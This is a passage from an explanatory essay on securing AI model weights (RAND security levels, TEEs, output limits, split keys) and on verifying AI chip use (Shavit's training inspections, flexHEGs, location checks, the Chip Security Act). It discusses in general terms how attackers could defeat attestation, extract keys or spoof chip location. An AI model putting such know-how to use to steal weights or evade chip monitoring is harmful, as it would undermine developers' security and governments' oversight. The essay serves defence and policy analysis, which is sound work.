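RAND's requirement for independent layers suggests a way to use a TEE even though it may fail. A developer can assume that an attacker will break the TEE, then check what else would stop them from stealing the weights.

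#### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are very large, so a slow enough connection can make them impractical to steal. One of RAND's examples is a server for researchers that sends out at most 400 kilobytes an hour. Copying a one-terabyte model at that rate would take about 285 years. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size, because compressed or partial copies may work well enough. Copying a tenth of the model would still take more than 28 years.

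At SL4, RAND wants hardware, such as a low-bandwidth cable, to limit the data leaving the protected area over all continuous connections. A software limit would fail if the machine running it were compromised. RAND suggests a yearly limit of about 5% of the weights' size. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or roughly 400 tokens (word fragments) a second at four bytes each. That rate may be plenty for a research group, but it is far too low for a large site that serves the public. If such a site sent out a million tokens a second, a thief who could disguise the weights as answers could steal the whole model in about three days.

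RAND's experts disagreed more about this measure than about most others. Some considered it extremely useful, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Thiergart and colleagues adopt it but say it works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need. They suggest reducing output by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its responses or combining results before sending them.

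RAND's 400-kilobyte-an-hour connection limit slows the theft of model weights because they are large, but a 256-bit data key is only 32 bytes and would get through in about a third of a second. If the encrypted weights sit in ordinary cloud storage, a thief who gets the key out can decrypt them elsewhere. The limit therefore protects the weights only if the encrypted file is behind it too. RAND's SL4 rules meet this condition because they keep all stored weights inside the protected area. Cloud customers typically keep the encrypted file in the provider's storage, which does not meet it.

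#### Guards and tamper-evident hardware

Guards and inspections are the most direct defense against interposers. At SL4, RAND calls for guards and digital systems to prevent any one or two people from reaching the servers without further approval. At SL5, it adds inspections, perhaps weekly, for drilled holes, replaced cables and unfamiliar devices. An inspector who knows what a memory module should look like would have a good chance of noticing an extra circuit board beneath it.

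Thiergart and colleagues want the chips themselves to detect tampering, and possibly erase their secrets in response, wherever readable data exists, including in the computing cores and memory. They also want buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery, to confirm that memory isolation works and that the chips reject unsigned firmware. Such a test could catch a counterfeit or faulty chip, but it would probably miss a subtle flaw in genuine firmware.

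At SL5, RAND's alternative to a completely isolated network is a sealed device built only to run and fine-tune models. The device would hold the weights permanently and have no function for exporting them, and its circuits would enforce these restrictions. Banks and certificate authorities protect their most valuable keys with similar devices, called hardware security modules. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device for AI models and listed many unsolved design problems, including how to copy weights from one device to another.

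#### Split keys

A developer can split the data key between two services run by separate teams, so that the loader needs both parts and one bribed administrator cannot release the key. This is useful because NVIDIA's threat model does not cover a compromised key-release administrator. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same principle more broadly by requiring two people to authorise critical operations on protected models.

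Splitting the key does not stop a forged attestation report if both services rely on that report. The second service should check something else, such as whether the processor is on a list of machines in guarded rooms, or whether anyone scheduled a restart. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. A thief with a forged report would then have to act during the short periods when the service is online. Once the loader has combined the parts of the key in the CVM's memory, the split offers no further protection.

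#### Where these defences are available

Each of these measures works only if someone loyal to the developer operates it. A customer that wants to steal the weights can replace the slow cable, and a hostile government can give orders to the guards. Split keys are a partial exception, because the developer can keep both services on its own premises. But they do not help once a machine at the site has the key. A developer can therefore build several independent layers of protection in its own data centre and perhaps in a trusted cloud, but elsewhere it has little beyond the TEE.

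The strictest version of this approach also limits who can use the model. Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 network has no outside connections and serves only the developer's research and internal use. They argue that this suits a company close to automating AI research, because its best models may be worth more inside the company than as a product. A company that depends on selling access to its best model would find the restriction hard to accept.

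### What developers say they deploy

Thiergart noted in her talk that AI companies do not publicly state their security levels, so outsiders have to estimate them.

Anthropic has published the most relevant plans, in an early sketch of a trusted loader and a paper with Pattern Labs, but neither shows that Claude's weights now run inside TEEs.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell confidential computing, but a company can sell it without using it for its own models. Apple does use attested servers for its own AI service, although it presents them mainly as protection for users' data.

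The evidence for OpenAI is even thinner. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, is listed as a contributor to the SL5 draft, along with several Anthropic employees and former security chiefs from Google DeepMind and Google Cloud. The draft states that being listed does not necessarily mean endorsing its contents, and helping to write a standard is different from following it. The task force aims for frontier companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

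*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter essay, estimates that frontier companies are at roughly SL3. This is one commentator's judgement, but it fits with other signs that the higher levels remain a goal. For example, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach that level.

If the estimate is right, a capable state probably does not need to break a TEE. SL3 is meant to stop criminals and insiders, and RAND stresses that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. A state could recruit an employee or look for an unencrypted copy of the weights. Better TEE firmware would do little to keep such a company's weights from a state until the company had closed those easier routes.

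## Verifying how chips are used compared with hiding weights

A key service uses an attestation report to check what a server is running. A government could use a similar report to check what the owner of an AI chip has used it for. Researchers in compute governance, the regulation of AI through the chips that train and run it, want to use such reports to check claims about training and perhaps to enforce limits on it. They would rely on many of the same components as confidential computing, including closed firmware, but they would need them to produce an accurate record of use rather than to keep a model owner's weights secret.

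Most schemes for verifying how chips are used rely on signed records, limits on use or location checks. A signed record gives details of a training run, such as how much computing it took, and an inspector can trace the record to a particular chip. A limit on use stops the chip from working without a valid licence or beyond an agreed amount of computing. A location check establishes roughly where the chip is, which matters because the United States bans exports of its most powerful AI chips to China.

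### Shavit's proposal for inspecting training runs

Much of this work starts from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Shavit imagines a government that wants to know whether a company or another country has broken a rule on large training runs. In this scenario, the chips' owner may cheat, but only if it expects to still appear compliant.

At random moments, each chip's firmware briefly pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to the owner's storage. The firmware also hashes the copy, then either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to or signs it and sends it to a server the government trusts. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each copy.

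The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. When an inspector finds a hash of weights on a chip, the owner has to produce the transcript of the run that led to those weights. Even one chip's share of a model contains millions of numbers, so it should be very hard to invent a different training history that ends in exactly the same weights. Shavit considers this plausible but does not prove it. The two sides would check the transcript by a method that hides the data and weights from the inspector.

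Finally, the countries that make chips track who owns each one. Otherwise an owner could train on chips that no inspector knew about.

A large training run occupies thousands of chips, and an inspector needs to catch only one of them. If a run uses a share *k* of the owner's chips, each chip makes *f* copies a day on average, and inspectors look back over *t* days, the number of inspections needed for a probability *p* of success is roughly:

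n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − k(1 − e^(−ft)))

In one of Shavit's examples, a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations would occupy about 4,030 H100s for a year. If the owner has 100,000 H100s, the run uses about 4% of them. If each chip in the run makes a copy every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of making at least one in 30 days. Each inspected chip therefore has about a 3.8% chance of holding evidence, and about 60 inspections a year give a 90% chance of finding some. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would occupy only ten of the owner's chips for a year. Catching it would take about 24,300 inspections, so the method is practical only for very large runs.

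Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could catch runs of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumes ten million chips worldwide, so it would need revising as that number grows.

This method relies heavily on the firmware, which has to find the weights in memory, hash them correctly at moments it picks at random, and keep the owner from altering the hashes. The chipmaker must sign only firmware that does this and stop owners from reinstalling older versions. Shavit sees no simple way for a chip to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so inspectors would have to exempt some chips.

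Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation. The proposal relies on inspectors to detect the attack afterwards, on the assumption that most hardware attacks damage the chip. Interposers have since weakened that assumption, because an owner can remove one from a memory socket before the inspector arrives. This matters most for chips that cannot attest their own firmware, because Shavit would have the host's CPU manage their logging.

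### Sealing a supervisor in with the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes new hardware instead. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned the work. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) would put an AI chip and a small "guarantee processor" inside the same tamper-proof enclosure. The processor would have access to all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip. It could sign a claim such as "this model took fewer than X operations to train" without revealing the exact figure.

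If anyone tried to open the enclosure, a circuit would wipe the device's secrets, including the key that signs its claims, and could also destroy the chip. The circuit would work independently of the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

A flexHEG could also enforce rules. It might block computations above a certain size unless it had a current licence, or stop working if it missed a quarterly firmware update. Several states might have to sign any change to the rules, so that no single state could use the rules against the others.

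FlexHEGs would also hide weights by encrypting them before they left the enclosure. This protection would have to withstand a state that possesses the hardware, a problem today's TEEs have not solved. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEGs is feasible but think the physical security and verification methods could take several years to develop. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also describes flexHEGs as conceptual and recommends pursuing simpler licensing schemes in parallel.

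Early versions could use existing confidential computing, with a custom network card as the guarantee processor and locks, seals and cameras in place of the enclosure. The companion report, Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), covers changes to hardware, firmware and software. A firmware change would probably be quickest because it could work on chips owners already have, but the verifier would have to rely on the chipmaker's code.

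Even a perfect flexHEG could not detect what somebody does with the result of a computation. For example, it could not distinguish a user searching a program for flaws to fix from one searching for flaws to exploit.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to verify an agreement, so verification relies less on any single device. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. Many of the technologies still need to be built or tested.

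### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Location checks are closer to practical use. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the main method, which works because modern GPUs can prove their identity. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the GPU a message and times the authenticated reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply limits how far away the GPU can be.

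For example, a GPU in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, could reply to a landmark in Singapore within several milliseconds. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least about 17 milliseconds. The owner can make the GPU seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer.

This method locates the GPU's secret key rather than the GPU itself. An owner who extracted the key could leave it on a computer in Malaysia and ship the GPU to China. Chuang and colleagues extracted Intel's keys, not NVIDIA's, so this attack is still hypothetical for GPUs. They recommend location checks as a defence against stolen keys, but that works only if the check does not depend on a key the attacker could also steal.

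Ordinary attestation does not prove where a chip is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, points out that Google publishes the start-up firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so anyone can run it on an Intel server at home and get a report that looks as if it came from Google's data centre. Intel has published a standard that would let an operator sign a statement that it has a particular processor, but the tools for it are not yet available. Even with those tools, a verifier would have to trust the operator, which is difficult if the operator is the one under suspicion.

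#### What the bill requires

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is meant to stop the smuggling of American AI chips. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. The version it approved does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and the Commerce Department could waive some requirements if they harmed American competitiveness.

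Exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion within a year of the Act becoming law, according to the committee's text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. Companies' sworn statements could also count, according to Infobae (2026). MIT Technology Review considers location signals from the chip the hardest option to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found them the cheapest. If the Commerce Department chose audits, the scheme would not depend on closed firmware.

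The bill would show where chips are without disabling them. Reuters reported in 2025 that Representative Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, also planned to require that chips not start without a proper licence. Infobae reports that he will propose licences for operating advanced chips next year. The firmware would then have to enforce the licensing rules as well as provide evidence.

The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already contains the Chip Security Act. As of November, the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed the chip measures on 3 December, while Congress was still negotiating the final text.

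#### NVIDIA's position

NVIDIA's public and private statements seem to conflict. In March 2026, an industry association that includes NVIDIA called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports Foster's claim that NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that they could meet the requirements. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes NVIDIA as calling software location checks "technically feasible to develop" and notes that prototypes already work on H100s.

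On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking which GPUs they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA will also inspect customers' sites. However, the tool sends no data directly to NVIDIA and cannot find smuggled chips by itself, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*.

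NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 there was no evidence of diversion. In a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He said NVIDIA had complied with export controls. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) adds that he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track.

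A location check also doesn't show who is using a chip remotely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Chinese developers had been renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on such rentals in November.

### What each scheme leaves to firmware

| Scheme | Work done by firmware | Evidence that does not depend on it |
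|---|---|---|
| Shavit's training inspections | Copies weights at random times, hashes them and protects the record | Ownership register, physical inspection, checks of the transcript |
| FlexHEG | Observes the chip, signs claims and optionally enforces rules | Enclosure and physical inspection |
| Timed location check | Protects the GPU's identity key and signs replies | The landmark server's clock |
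| Operating licence | Checks the licence and refuses to run without one | The issuer's list of licences |
| Audit under the Chip Security Act | None | Chips counted on site |

The firmware on a flexHEG's guarantee processor would be open source. In the other schemes that use firmware, a government would mostly have to trust closed code signed by NVIDIA or another chipmaker.

### How the two aims differ

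| | Hiding weights | Verifying use |
|---|---|---|
| Property needed | Secrecy for as long as the weights are valuable | Records accurate enough to expose large violations |
| Adversary | A thief, who may or may not run the host | The chips' owner, who may be a state |
| Physical access | Depends on the site; hard to get in a well-guarded one | Normal, because the owner has the chips |
| Failures tolerated | None that exposes the weights or their key | Some false reports, if other evidence contradicts them |
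| Chance of detection | Uncertain, as some attacks leave no visible trace | Rises with the number of independent inspections |
| Recovery | Nobody can recall stolen weights | Inspectors can recheck the chips and replace keys, but cannot erase a finished model |

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* also explains the difference between secrecy and accuracy. If several operators run the same computation, one honest operator can expose another's false answer, so adding operators makes the result more reliable. But each operator that holds a secret is another place it can leak from, as in the earlier calculation of leaks across many hosts.

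Verification can also deter cheating without being perfect. Petrie and colleagues use a simple game-theory model to suggest that an agreement between rival states could last if detection were quick enough to keep a cheater's chance of winning the AI race at or below 75%. The states would also have to believe that uncoordinated development carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and not value winning much more than the existing balance of power. These thresholds depend on the model's assumptions. No comparable calculation helps the owner of AI model weights, because a thief who already has the weights may not care about being caught.

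The advantage in recovery is smaller than it appears. Shavit warns that once a forbidden training run has finished, its owner can copy the weights without anyone noticing. Inspectors therefore need to catch the run while it is under way, or at least before the model spreads. Large runs can last for months, which gives inspectors some time.

Verification also has to protect secrets, because developers won't agree to inspections that expose their training data and weights. Shavit's proposal reduces this problem by leaving the data with the owner and giving the government mainly hashes. A flexHEG would have access to everything that passes through the chip, so a flaw in it could both leak the weights and falsify the record of how the chip was used.

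### Checking 60 chips

Suppose 5% of the chips in a large fleet send false reports. An inspector picks 60 chips at random and checks each with a method that does not depend on its firmware. The chance that none of the 60 sends false reports is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that does, and a single case is enough to justify a wider investigation.

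Now suppose the inspector checks each chip by requesting another signed report. Firmware that produced a false report the first time can produce it again, with a valid signature. The inspector then has no chance of finding anything, whether they inspect 60 chips or 6,000.

Real methods will fall somewhere in between:

| Chance that the check exposes a false report | Chance of finding at least one among 60 chips |
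|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 0% | 0% |

The middle rows apply only if the check succeeds or fails independently on each chip, but a flaw in shared firmware can affect every chip at once. If there is a 50% chance that the check works on every chip and a 50% chance that it works on none, the chance of success falls from 78% to about 48%. More inspections cannot raise it above 50%.

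A cheater can also misuse fewer chips. If 1% of the chips send false reports, checking 60 gives only a 45% chance of finding one, and the inspector needs to check about 300 for a 95% chance. If the cheating continued at the same rate, twelve rounds of 60, each with a new random sample, would have a chance above 99.9% of finding at least one.

All of this assumes that the inspector has a complete list of chips. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination. If a country does its forbidden training on chips like these, an inspector who checks a random sample of its registered chips will not detect it.

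### When the suspect owns the hardware

The first objection to using this hardware for verification is physical access. A verifier has to trust chips in a building owned by the party being checked, and TEEs protect weights least when the attacker controls the site. The owner can spend months on an attack and practise on spare chips.

Extracted keys make this worse, because a scheme that accepted reports from any genuine chip could fail completely after a single extraction. If a register linked every key to one chip and one place, an owner with one extracted key could falsify only that chip's history. Inspectors might also notice if the work reported under that key exceeded what one chip can do.

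But an owner who can easily extract one key may be able to extract thousands. DDRop and TEE.fail require physical work on each machine, which slows down a small group of criminals more than a government. A software flaw that exposed keys would be worse, because the owner could use it on a whole data centre at once.

Closed firmware is also a bigger problem for states checking each other than for a model owner. A government inspecting a rival's chips may worry that the chipmaker helped the rival by adding a secret way to turn off the logging. Shavit raises this possibility and suggests that verifiers may need more confidence in the firmware when checking powerful states.

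The inspected country, in turn, may suspect that firmware in American chips can leak its models or shut down its data centres. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips. NVIDIA denied building any, but whether or not the suspicion was sincere, closed code made it hard to disprove. China would have a stronger reason to refuse chips that stop working without a foreign licence.

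Premise 2, that outsiders cannot check the firmware, matters much more for verifying how chips are used than for hiding weights. Evidence for an international agreement has to convince people who distrust both the chipmaker and its government, and the chipmaker's signature will not convince them.

Petrie and colleagues draw the same conclusion and want flexHEGs to be fully open and auditable. Experts from rival states would review the design documents and source code together, then take sample chips apart to check that they match. International monitors would oversee chip factories. Open roots of trust such as Caliptra could provide a starting point, but a government could still compel a chipmaker to sign a malicious update. A state that makes its own chips could also leave the agreement by producing chips without the monitoring hardware.

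Buyers may avoid monitored chips too. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who opposes the chip bills compares them with Congress's 1998 satellite export rules, which led foreign manufacturers to sell satellites without American parts. He fears that AI companies will turn to Chinese chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. The satellite case supports his concern, but Huawei's domestic sales are weaker evidence because US export controls already keep NVIDIA's best chips out of China.

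### Evidence from outside the chip

These objections are strongest against a scheme that relies on the chip alone. The sampling calculation shows how much another source of evidence matters, and several are available.

#### Physical inspections

An inspector can count chips, compare serial numbers with a register, and look for interposers or damaged seals. Shavit suggests moving servers to a neutral site if an owner does not want foreign inspectors in its data centre. These inspections are good at finding missing chips, but they show little about what the chips have computed.

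Inspections also have to come at unpredictable times, because an owner who knows when inspectors will arrive can remove an interposer or borrow chips to replace missing ones. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, rightly criticises the Chip Security Act for requiring only "periodic" audits.

#### Recomputation

A verifier can test a training transcript by repeating part of the calculation on hardware it trusts. Repeating a whole run would take as much computing as the original, but the verifier can use the intermediate weights to repeat only some stretches. If a transcript divides a run into 1,000 equal stretches, repeating 60 of them requires about 6% of the original computing. If those 60 are chosen at random and 5% of all the stretches are false, the verifier has a 95% chance of finding at least one false stretch.

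Training is not perfectly reproducible, so the verifier has to decide how much difference in the results to allow. The owner would also need to let the trusted hardware process its data without revealing it. Recomputation is probably the best available check on declared training runs, but it cannot detect undeclared ones.

#### Network taps

A network tap, a device that copies or measures traffic on a cable, could help find undeclared training runs. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly, while running a finished model requires far less communication. Heavy traffic among thousands of chips that are supposedly answering users' questions would therefore be suspicious.

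Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the traffic between them to protect weights. Someone tapping that traffic would then see its volume and timing but not its contents. A developer that hides its weights this way also makes its training harder for outsiders to verify, unless it gives them the keys or another way to check.

#### Power data

A power meter gives cruder evidence but does not depend on the chip's firmware. An H100 server module can draw up to about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw about 7 megawatts at full load, excluding cooling and other equipment. If the owner reports that the modules were idle while the site used that much electricity, something is wrong. The owner can disguise the pattern of a training run by adding pointless work, but this increases the site's total electricity use.

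A verifier cannot use power data to distinguish forbidden training from permitted training, or from any other work that keeps chips busy. The data is most useful for estimating the most computing a site could have done. The verifier has to control the meter and make sure the site has no other power supply.

#### Informants and published models

People inside an organisation can reveal a violation that no instrument detects. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which passed the Senate in 2026 and would give whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines collected because of their information. Such rewards may work well against companies and smugglers, but a government that runs a secret programme can punish informants and keep them from leaving the country.

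Published weights can also contain evidence of which chips trained a model. Fernholz reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed weights that Chinese companies had released openly. He found patterns suggesting that companies including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had trained some of their models on Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China. The analysis required no access to the chips or cooperation from their owners. But it does not show where the chips were, and the companies might have used them in another country without breaking export law. The method also works only if a company releases its weights.
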